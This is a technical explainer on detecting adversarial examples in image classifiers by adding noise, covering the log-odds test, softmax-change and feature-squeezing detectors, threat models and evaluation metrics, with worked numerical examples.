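# Detecting adversarial examples by adding noise: log-odds and softmax-change tests

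## Adversarial examples, detectors and how they are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would not notice, and a classifier that had correctly labelled the photograph "cat" now labels it "dog". Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors demonstrated this on neural networks in 2013, and attempts to train models to resist such changes have had only partial success.

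Some researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples. One family of detectors runs the classifier on the input and on copies with random noise added, and flags the input when the outputs differ too much. These detectors catch most adversarial examples from standard attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who knows how they work, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

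### Logits, softmax and log-odds

An image classifier takes the pixel values x and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written f_y(x) for class y, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_y(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Together, these numbers form the softmax vector p(x). People read its entries as class probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right 90% of the time when its top entry is 0.9.

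Suppose a classifier knows three classes and a picture of a cat produces these values (the numbers are invented):

| Class | Logit | Softmax | Log-odds against "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.0 | 0.876 | |
| dog | 3.0 | 0.118 | −2.0 |
| truck | 0.0 | 0.006 | −5.0 |

The last column holds the pairwise log-odds, f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is the logit of another class z minus the logit of the predicted class y. It is called log-odds because it equals the logarithm of p_z(x)/p_y(x). It cannot be positive on the original input, because y is the class with the highest logit there, but it can become positive when noise is added and y is kept fixed. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, here 2.0.

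The same change in log-odds can have a large or tiny effect on softmax values, depending on how confident the prediction is. With two classes, raising the log-odds of the top class from 10 to 12 raises its softmax value by about 0.00004. Lowering them from 1 to −1, a change of the same size, lowers its softmax value by 0.46. A detector that uses log-odds can therefore pick up changes in very confident predictions that a detector that uses softmax would mostly miss.

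### The attacker's budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition: x' is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the distance between them is at most some small ε and the model misclassifies x'. Without the distance limit, the attacker's problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Many papers also require that the model classify x correctly. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

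The number ε limits how much the attacker can change the image, and its meaning depends on the distance used to measure the change. Most papers on images use either the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ distance) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 distance). An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε, while an L2 limit lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

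The standard example of a limit on the attacker's changes is ε = 8/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 colour values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by up to 8, about 3% of the range. If the attacker changes all of them by 8, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74 with values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

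A small budget is enough to ruin an ordinary classifier's accuracy. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, one of the two main papers on noise tests, picked the smallest budget at which almost every attack succeeded. This was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks cut the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model from 96.2% to 2.6%. A budget just above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, so nothing can be learned about the classifier from its errors at that budget.

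Real attackers are not bound by such limits and can rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a system that fails even under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Nearly all tests of noise detectors include the same two attacks. Both use the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong.

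Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes each pixel value by at most a fixed budget, ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts at a random point within ε of the original image. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves every pixel value a small amount up or down according to the gradient's sign, and clips any change that exceeds ε. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0–255 scale, and 20 steps for their hardest test.

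Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger. A single large step cut the accuracy of their wide, normally trained network from 95.2% to 32.7%, while PGD cut it to 3.5%. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggests that gradient methods won't find much stronger attacks. PGD remains the usual benchmark, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

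The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a loss built from logits. For a target class t, that loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with a minimum value of −κ. In the cat example above, with "dog" as the target, the loss starts at 5 − 3 = 2. If κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum once the "dog" logit equals the highest of the others, and after that the attack can only improve its objective by shrinking the change. With a larger κ, the target's logit must exceed the others by κ to reach the minimum, which produces more confident mistakes.

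A binary search finds a suitable c, which is easier when the loss is built on logits rather than softmax. Near a clean image, a softmax loss is almost flat. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2^−20 there, compared with 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example. No single c can balance the two terms across such a range.

PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, even after the label has flipped, so the classifier tends to assign abnormally high confidence to the wrong class. Carlini-Wagner examples tend to lie abnormally close to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. Tramèr and colleagues identify these two properties as the reason standard attacks are easy to detect. Adversarial examples need not have either property, because an attacker can aim for ordinary confidence and an ordinary distance from the boundary.

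Not every attack labelled "CW" searches for the smallest change. Many papers, including one by Mądry and colleagues, use the label for PGD run on the Carlini-Wagner loss with a fixed budget.

### Rejecting an input instead of classifying it

A defence can try to classify an adversarial image correctly, or it can detect the attack and refuse to answer. Early defences mostly tried to classify correctly and failed, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes the turn to detection as a response to that failure. Refusing seems easier because the detector does not need to know what the image really shows.

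Detecting adversarial examples may not be much easier than classifying them correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts a detector as robust on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would be perfect. He proves that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that has no option to reject inputs and is equally robust at ε/2.

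The construction takes an input altered by at most ε/2 and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts the input, the construction returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the construction searches all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. Such a point always exists, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the returned label is correct.

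The result is useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, though nobody could run that search on a real network to get a usable classifier. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known figure without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. Later attacks broke many of those detectors completely, which makes it less likely that the claims reflected real breakthroughs.

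### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

The detectors discussed here compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is informative without the other. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors that had caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, these detectors could reach a detection rate of 70% only by also flagging 40% of the clean images.

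Some papers report the true and false positive rates under one heading. Roth and colleagues, for example, report a "detection rate" for both clean and attacked images, and the rate on clean images is the false positive rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three clean images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three adversarial images score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the adversarial image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78.

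AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it makes them look somewhat better than they are in practice because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If clean and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### What the attacker knows

All these figures depend on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker knows the classifier, including its weights, but doesn't know that a detector is in use. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the detector, including its statistic, its thresholds and the kind of noise it adds. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker in between, who knows the type of detector but has to train a substitute and hope that examples that fool the substitute also fool the original.

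The older terms "white-box" and "gray-box" mean different things in different papers. Roth and colleagues call PGD against the classifier alone a "white-box" attack. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the detector, and call an attacker unaware of the detector "gray-box". Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who does not even know the classifier's architecture. A 99% detection rate against a "white-box attack" can therefore come from a test in which the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

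Security practice assumes that the attacker knows the defence method, since methods leak. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" that does not suggest it will survive further attacks, so a detector that passes this test still needs harder ones. They allow the defender to keep some secrets if these are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Noise drawn afresh for every input qualifies, because an adaptive attacker who knows its distribution still cannot know the next draw.

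### The noise probe

Let η be random noise with standard deviation s, added to the pixels of x. If x is an ordinary photograph, a well-trained classifier should give nearly the same output on x + η as on x. The output often changes more when x is an adversarial example from a standard attack. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat has logits of 3.0 for "cat" and 4.5 for "dog", and with noise these become 3.6 and 4.1. The prediction is still "dog", but the log-odds have moved by 1.0 towards the true class. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues (ICML 2019) flags an input when the shift towards some other class z is unusually large compared with the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of such shifts on clean data. The softmax-change test, used by Yu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2019), flags an input when noise changes p(x) as a whole by more than a threshold. They intended it to be used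 with a second test, which measures how easily a fresh attack can change the input's label.

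## Computing the log-odds test

To run the log-odds test, the defender first measures how adding noise to clean images changes the classifier's log-odds, then compares each new input with those measurements. The first stage takes a lot of computation but only has to be done once. The test uses only the classifier's logits and requires no retraining. The softmax vector also works, since it determines the log-odds, as long as the classifier does not round small probabilities to zero.

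### The change under noise

Let y be the class that the classifier predicts for x. For every other class z, the defender computes the pairwise log-odds:

f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

A classifier with K classes gives K − 1 of these numbers, which is nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. The defender then draws noise η, runs the classifier on x + η, and computes how far each number has moved:

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x)

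A positive value means the noise moved the log-odds towards z. The class y remains the prediction on the original input, even if the classifier predicts another class for the noisy copy.

Rearranging the terms gives:

g_{y,z}(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_z(x)] − [f_y(x + η) − f_y(x)]

The quantity g is the rise in the logit of z minus the rise in the logit of y when noise is added. If the noise adds the same amount to every logit, g is zero. If the noise lowers only the logit of y, g rises by the same amount for every z.

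Roth and colleagues also describe the change geometrically. The last layer of a typical classifier takes a vector of features φ(x), which the earlier layers have computed, and multiplies it by a weight vector for each class, so that f_y(x) = ⟨w_y, φ(x)⟩. The change is then

g_{y,z}(x, η) = ⟨w_z − w_y, φ(x + η) − φ(x)⟩

The change in log-odds between classes y and z depends only on how far the noise moves the features along w_z − w_y, the direction that separates the two classes. Noise can move the features a long way perpendicular to this direction without changing the log-odds.

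### The standardised score

To find out which changes are normal, the defender takes clean training images of class y, adds many noise draws to each, and computes the mean and variance of the changes:

μ_{y,z} = E[g_{y,z}(x, η)]

σ²_{y,z} = E[(g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z})²]

Both averages run over the images of class y and over the noise draws. The order of the classes matters because μ_{cat,dog} comes from pictures of cats and μ_{dog,cat} from pictures of dogs, so there are K(K − 1) pairs, which is 90 on CIFAR-10 and 999,000 on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues expect the mean to be slightly positive in general, since noise tends to make a classifier a little less certain of the right answer.

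For a new input, the defender standardises each change and averages over the noise draws:

ḡ_{y,z}(x) = average over η of [g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}] / σ_{y,z}

Roth and colleagues use 256 noisy copies for each kind of noise. Running the classifier once on a copy gives the logits of all classes, so the same 256 copies serve for every z. The defender does not need to keep the individual results, because averaging the copies' logits before computing the score gives the same number as averaging the copies' individual scores. The test therefore depends on two vectors, the logits of the original input and the average logits of its noisy copies.

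The averaged scores of clean images have a standard deviation below 1 because σ_{y,z} measures the spread of single draws. That spread comes partly from differences between images and partly from the noise, and averaging over 256 draws removes nearly all of the noise's contribution. If the two contributed equally to the variance, the averaged scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and a score of 2 would lie 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The defender should therefore set thresholds from the scores of real images rather than from a table of the normal distribution.

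Another mistake is to omit the square root when computing the standard deviation σ_{y,z}. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which reimplemented the test on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), defines σ_{y,z} as the mean squared deviation, which is the variance. Using that formula multiplies a pair's scores by 2 if its standard deviation is 0.5 and by 2.5 if it is 0.4, which distorts comparisons between classes.

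### Why each pair needs its own mean and standard deviation

Some classes resemble each other more than others do. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they suggest this is because the two share many features. Accuracy varied across classes in much the same way in the different architectures they compared, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns) always above 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

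*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports something similar for networks trained with adversarial examples. Attacks often made the networks classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats on CIFAR-10, but almost never made them classify a dog as a truck on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. These results count errors and don't measure log-odds under noise, so they support the case for separate statistics only indirectly. Still, noise probably moves a picture of a cat towards "dog" more easily than towards "truck".

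Noise can also push a network towards particular classes. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes an experiment with 100 images of pure Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as CIFAR-10. A DenseNet classified all 100 as "cat", and a ResNet classified all 100 as "bird". Two other networks also assigned the images only to these two classes, mostly "cat". Light noise added to a photograph may not have the same effect. If it does push clean images towards "bird", μ_{y,bird} will be high for many classes y, and the test subtracts it. The experiment also suggests that a defender should not reuse one network's statistics for another, even if both were trained on the same data.

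Suppose that for clean pictures of cats, changes towards "dog" have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and changes towards "truck" have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. A change of 1.4 towards "dog" then scores (1.4 − 0.2)/0.5 = 2.4, while the same change towards "truck" scores 1.4/0.4 = 3.5. With a threshold of 3 for both, the test flags only the change towards "truck".

A defender who sets a separate threshold for every pair could skip the standardisation and flag the same inputs, because the score exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the average raw change exceeds μ_{y,z} + τσ_{y,z}. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat the standardisation as a detail that an attacker can ignore. The defender needs it to use one threshold for all pairs, or to compare classes to find the true label.

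Later detectors have normalised the change in other ways. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, divide the change in the classifier's output by the change in its internal features on the same input. An input scores high if its output moves a lot while its features move little. Instead of random noise, they apply up to six image transformations, which they train on clean images to disturb the features while keeping the output stable. The defender doesn't have to collect statistics for every pair of classes and needs no attacked images to fit the detector.

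### The decision rule

Each pair has a threshold τ_{y,z}, which the defender chooses to keep the false positive rate low, for example at 1%. The test flags x if at least one class reaches its threshold:

max over z ≠ y of [ḡ_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}] ≥ 0

The test flags an input only for changes towards another class. If noise makes the classifier more certain of its original prediction, the changes are negative, and the test does not flag the input no matter how large the changes are. Roth and colleagues repeat the test with several kinds of noise and take a majority vote.

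The table below works through an invented example with two images, using the means and standard deviations given above. One is a clean photograph of a cat. The other is a photograph of a dog that an attacker has changed so that the classifier predicts "cat".

| | Clean cat | Attacked dog |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of cat, dog, truck | 6, 4, 0 | 12, 3, 1 |
| Average logits with noise | 5.8, 4.1, 0 | 7, 6, 1.5 |
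| Log-odds of dog against cat | −2 | −9 |
| The same with noise | −1.7 | −1 |
| Change towards dog | 0.3 | 8 |
| Score for dog | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| Change towards truck | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Score for truck | 0.5 | 13.8 |

The clean image's score for "dog" is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.2, and the attacked image's is (8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 15.6. With thresholds of 3, the test passes the clean image and flags the attacked one.

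On average, the classifier still favours "cat" on the noisy copies of the attacked image, by 7 to 6. A defender who only classified the noisy copies would probably have missed the attack. Roth and colleagues found the same on real adversarial examples. Small and moderate amounts of noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other competing class, but never made it the highest. They therefore use noise to detect attacks rather than to undo them.

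Tramèr and colleagues split the average change into two terms, which helps to explain where the high score comes from:

average change = [average log-odds with noise] + [f_y(x) − f_z(x)]

The term on the right is the classifier's confidence in y over z before any noise. For the clean image the sum is −1.7 + 2 = 0.3, and for the attacked image it is −1 + 9 = 8. The two images have similar log-odds with noise, so most of the difference between the two sums comes from the classifier's extreme confidence on the attacked image without noise, which is typical of PGD.

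A Carlini-Wagner example would get its score from the noisy log-odds instead, because it lies close to the decision boundary. If its logits for "cat" and "dog" are 5.1 and 5.0, and noise changes them to 4.1 and 5.9, the sum is 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the score is 3.4. This score is barely enough to flag the example, even though the noise reversed the prediction.

### Proposing a corrected label

Some systems need to know what an attacked image really shows. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects an attack on a stop sign. The car will not stop where it should if it discards the sign, but if it stops whenever it detects an attack, a tampered speed limit sign may make it stop in moving traffic.

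The log-odds scores already suggest a label, since noise tends to move an attacked image back towards its true class. The simplest corrector in Roth and colleagues' paper returns the class that is furthest above its threshold:

G(x) = the class z with the highest ḡ_{y,z}(x) − τ_{y,z}

The score and threshold for the original prediction y are both set to zero, so the corrector G keeps y when every other class is below its threshold. In the example, "dog" is 12.6 above its threshold, "truck" is 10.8 above, and "cat" is at zero, so G returns "dog".

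"Truck" comes close to winning even though noise raised its logit by only 0.5. The logit of "cat" fell by 5, which adds 5 to the change for every other class. If the standard deviation for "truck" had been 0.3 instead of 0.4, its score would have been 18.3 and the corrector would have returned "truck". A class can therefore win just because its changes on clean images vary little, even if the image doesn't belong to it.

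Roth and colleagues get better results with logistic regression, especially when several classes are far above their thresholds. For each predicted class y, they train a separate logistic classifier that takes all K − 1 scores as input and outputs the corrected label. On CIFAR-10 this means ten classifiers with nine inputs each. The one for "cat" could learn to give little weight to a high "truck" score when the "dog" score is also high.

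The logistic classifiers must be trained on attacked images with known true labels, and Roth and colleagues make these images with PGD. The detection rule and the simple corrector don't need such training, although Roth and colleagues used some attacked images to choose the thresholds. They acknowledge that classifiers trained on one attack might not work on another, but theirs also worked on attacks they weren't trained on.

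The corrector is a second classifier, so it could give the attacker a second target. Roth and colleagues argue that it is hard to attack because it is a shallow model with few inputs, all of which depend on random noise. This may be true, but an attacker who evades the test doesn't need to fool the corrector, because it only runs on inputs that the test has flagged.

Correcting labels also makes false alarms more harmful. If the test flags a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the simple corrector replaces the right label with a wrong one. A system that only rejects inputs could pass the image to a person instead.

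With two classes, there is only one other label to choose. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) use a two-class version of the test on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, where the classifier decides whether a patient is healthy. They add Gaussian noise and flag an image if the output moves towards the other class by more than two standard deviations of the changes on clean images. They then take that other class as the true one.

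Their version measures the change in a sigmoid's output rather than the change in log-odds. The sigmoid is the two-class counterpart of softmax, so like a test on softmax values, this version misses most changes in very confident predictions.

Morimoto and colleagues correct the classifier's labels without using noise. They take an input that a detector has flagged and attack it again, following the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, until the label changes. The method requires no training and no statistics from clean images, and it works with any detector. It relies on the attacked image lying just across the boundary from its true class. They expect it to work less well against attacks that end far from the boundary, and against targeted attacks towards a class the classifier had considered unlikely.

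### Training a network to replace the rule

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini et al., 2019) replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network that classifies inputs as clean or adversarial. The network takes the logits of the original image and the average logits of its noisy copies, a total of 20 numbers on CIFAR-10. It detected adversarial examples better than the fixed rule.

The network and the fixed rule both use only these 20 numbers, but the rule discards much of their information. It gives the same score to log-odds that move from −2 to −1.7 and to log-odds that move from −20 to −19.7, although −20 might itself be a sign of an attack. It also considers each class separately, so nine scores of 2.5 do not trigger a flag if every threshold is 3. The network can learn to use the starting values and to combine evidence from several classes. It can also learn to flag images on which noise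 has unusually little effect, which the fixed rule always passes.

The clean logits alone can contain a lot of information about an attack. Li, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, ran PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that it usually raised the average of an image's 1,000 logits. The log-odds test cannot detect a rise shared by all logits, because the test subtracts one logit from another, which cancels the rise.

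Li and colleagues then trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to recover the original label from the logits of an attacked image, without adding noise or using the image. When PGD had attacked a ResNet-50, this network recovered 75.4% of labels, while a single-layer network recovered 41.9%. Much of the useful information came from a few fixed classes, whose logits the attack changed regardless of which wrong label it produced. The attack had a budget of 16/255, eight times what Roth and colleagues used on ImageNet, and a weaker attack might leave fewer traces in the logits.

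A detector that also uses the clean logits might have its largest advantage when the noise is very weak. The changes in log-odds are then close to zero and give the fixed rule little information, but the clean logits are as informative as with stronger noise.

Like the logistic corrector, Hosseini and colleagues' network needs attacked images for training, and it may learn features that only some attacks produce. Li and colleagues found that their own network generalized to other attacks if they had similar properties to the attack it was trained on.

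## Computing the softmax-change test

The softmax-change test reduces the comparison between an image and its noisy copy to a single number. It needs no statistics for pairs of classes and no trained network, and the defender sets only one threshold. The number is the sum over all classes of the absolute change in softmax probability:

Δ(x, η) = Σ_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + η)|

Yu and colleagues draw η from a Gaussian distribution and flag x if Δ exceeds the threshold. Here are two invented examples with three classes:

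| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of the original | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| Softmax with noise | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 |
| Absolute changes | 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.01 |
| Δ | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The classifier keeps its prediction for both images, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag image B.

Softmax vectors sum to one, so the probability that some classes lose goes to the others, and Δ is twice the amount that moves. It ranges from 0, when the softmax vector stays the same, to 2, when the classifier goes from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. If noise changes the label, Δ is at least the original gap between the two highest softmax values. That gap can be tiny, so Δ can be small even when the label changes. For example, a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) flips the label but gives a Δ of only 0.04.

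The test ignores the direction of the change. If noise changes the softmax output for an image from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.90, 0.10), Δ is 0.60, even though the probability of the predicted class has risen. The log-odds test would not flag this image.

A defender who uses several noisy copies also has to decide whether to average before or after computing the score. The order doesn't matter in the log-odds test, but it does for Δ, which uses absolute values. Suppose the original softmax vector is (0.7, 0.3), one noisy copy gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.5, 0.5). Each copy has a Δ of 0.4, so the average score is 0.4. If the defender averages the noisy vectors first, the result is (0.7, 0.3), which has a Δ of zero. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the averaged vector, so its Δ measures consistent drift, and a defender who wants to measure how unstable the output is has to average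 the scores instead.

### Feature squeezing

The statistic comes from an earlier detector that used simplified copies of the image instead of noisy ones. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial examples. Their detector removes some of this detail, runs the classifier again and computes the same sum of absolute changes.

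One of their "squeezers" reduces the colour depth. To keep i bits per colour value, it multiplies the value (between 0 and 1) by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, every pixel of a greyscale image becomes black or white. If an attacker has raised a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to 0, as the original would. This hardly harms handwritten digits, but colour photographs visibly lose information below four bits.

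The other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated altered pixels. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a larger area of the image.

Different squeezers detect different attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one-bit colour detected only about 56% of the examples from a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. A 3-by-3 median filter detected at least 89%. Xu and colleagues therefore apply several squeezers and use the highest Δ. The drawback is that the highest Δ on a clean image comes from whichever squeezer damaged it most.

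"Feature Squeezing" sets the threshold using only clean training images, so that at most 5% of them exceed it. With the best combinations of squeezers, the thresholds were 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 threshold is high because the squeezers often change the classifier's answer on clean images. A 2-by-2 median filter alone reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%. A defender can therefore conclude little from a value of Δ without first measuring Δ on clean images with the same classifier and the same kind of disturbance.

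Squeezing is meant to erase the attacker's changes, while noise leaves them in place and moves the image to a random point nearby. Each draw of noise also gives a different copy of the image, so the defender can measure how the model's outputs vary, whereas a squeezer gives the same copy every time.

Other detectors of this type change the transformation or the measure of distance. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, mirror the image from left to right and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two softmax vectors:

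D = Σ_k p_k(x) log[p_k(x) / p_k(t(x))]

Here t(x) is the mirrored image. If mirroring rather than noise had produced the noisy vectors of images A and B, D would be about 0.02 for A and 0.54 for B, which is the same ranking that Δ gives. Bahat and colleagues report that several other distances between softmax vectors behave similarly.

They also use the score to find images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Its outputs on these images tend to be less stable than on images it gets right, although the difference is smaller than for adversarial examples. Some of a softmax test's false alarms may therefore be clean images that the classifier misclassified anyway, and rejecting those does less harm.

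### What simpler statistics discard

Some detectors use less of the softmax vector. The simplest statistic is the share of the m copies that keep the original label y:

S = (1/m) Σ_i 1[the prediction on copy i is y]

The term in the sum is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. This statistic needs only the predicted labels, but it discards every change in confidence too small to flip the label. It would miss image B, whose top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55. With ten copies, the statistic can take only eleven values, which limits the defender's choice of thresholds.

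Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a limit on when labels can flip. Let d_k be the change in the logit of class k. For noise to change the label from y to z, d_z − d_y must be at least as large as the original gap between the two logits, and therefore at least as large as the logit margin. This difference is also at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the whole vector of changes:

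logit margin ≤ d_z − d_y ≤ √2 · ‖d‖

The label cannot flip if the margin is greater than √2 · ‖d‖. In the log-odds example of an attacked dog, the logits of "cat", "dog" and "truck" went from (12, 3, 1) to (7, 6, 1.5). The vector of changes is (−5, 3, 0.5), and its length is about 5.9. √2 times this length is about 8.3, which is less than the margin of 9, so noise of this strength could not have flipped the label. The log-odds score for "dog" was nevertheless 15.6.

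The inequality also shows that label flips are partly redundant with the original output. An image with a small margin flips easily, and the defender can read the margin from the original logits without adding noise. Kalita and Singh conclude that checking for consistency adds little on clean images and is more useful when something, such as a PGD attack, has distorted the classifier's confidence.

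Their framework also measures the average change in the highest softmax value:

C = (1/m) Σ_i |max_k p_k(x) − max_k p_k(x + η_i)|

Kalita and Singh make their copies with six mild operations, including Gaussian noise, but the formula is the same for noise alone. C detects the fall from 0.99 to 0.55 but misses a flip from one class to another at the same confidence. If (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the highest value is 0.90 both times, so C is zero, while Δ is 1.70. Kalita and Singh combine C with S, which detects the flip.

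Another way to avoid this problem is to track the probability of the original class y, even if the noisy copy is classified differently. In the same example, this probability falls by 0.85. With two classes, Δ is twice the change in this probability. With more classes, Δ can be more than twice the change, because probability can also move between the other classes. If (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) becomes (0.40, 0.05, 0.55), the probability of the original class stays at 0.40, but the predicted label changes and Δ is 0.60.

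### The detector of Huang and colleagues

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, follow the probability of the original class and use the distribution of its changes over many noise draws. For each draw, they compute the relative fall:

r(x, η) = [p_y(x) − p_y(x + η)] / p_y(x)

For image A, the score is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and for image B it is 0.44/0.99, or about 0.44. The score is 1 if noise reduces the probability to zero, and negative if noise raises the probability.

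They repeat this for m draws, with m = 50 in one of their CIFAR-10 tests, and summarise the results by 17 quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of 5%. They feed these quantiles to a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a standard classifier that can learn curved boundaries. The support vector machine outputs a confidence score for the image being adversarial, and the detector flags the image if this score exceeds a threshold.

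Quantiles keep information that an average would lose. Suppose noise returns one in five copies of an image to its true class, with r close to 1, and has no effect on the others. The average of r is 0.2, the same as for an image on which every copy loses a fifth of its confidence. But the first image's quantiles are near 0 up to the 75% quantile and near 1 from the 85% quantile, while the second image's are all 0.2.

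Unlike the softmax-change test, this detector needs attacked images for training, which Huang and colleagues make from clean images with one chosen attack. It can also detect attacks it wasn't trained on. When they trained it on the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 98.7% when they trained it on Carlini-Wagner examples.

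Both figures come from a classifier retrained on noisy images so that noise would disturb its output less on clean inputs. Without this retraining, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner examples fell to about 77%. The retraining lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy by between 1% and 3%. The paper describes the detector as "model-agnostic" because it needs no access to the classifier's internals, but a defender who cannot retrain the classifier should expect results closer to 77%.

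### Saturation

Softmax barely registers changes in very confident predictions, which is known as saturation. The table shows the same log-odds shift of 8 from three starting points, with two classes:

| Logit gap before noise | Logit gap with noise | Log-odds shift | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.00001 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −4 | 8 | 1.93 |

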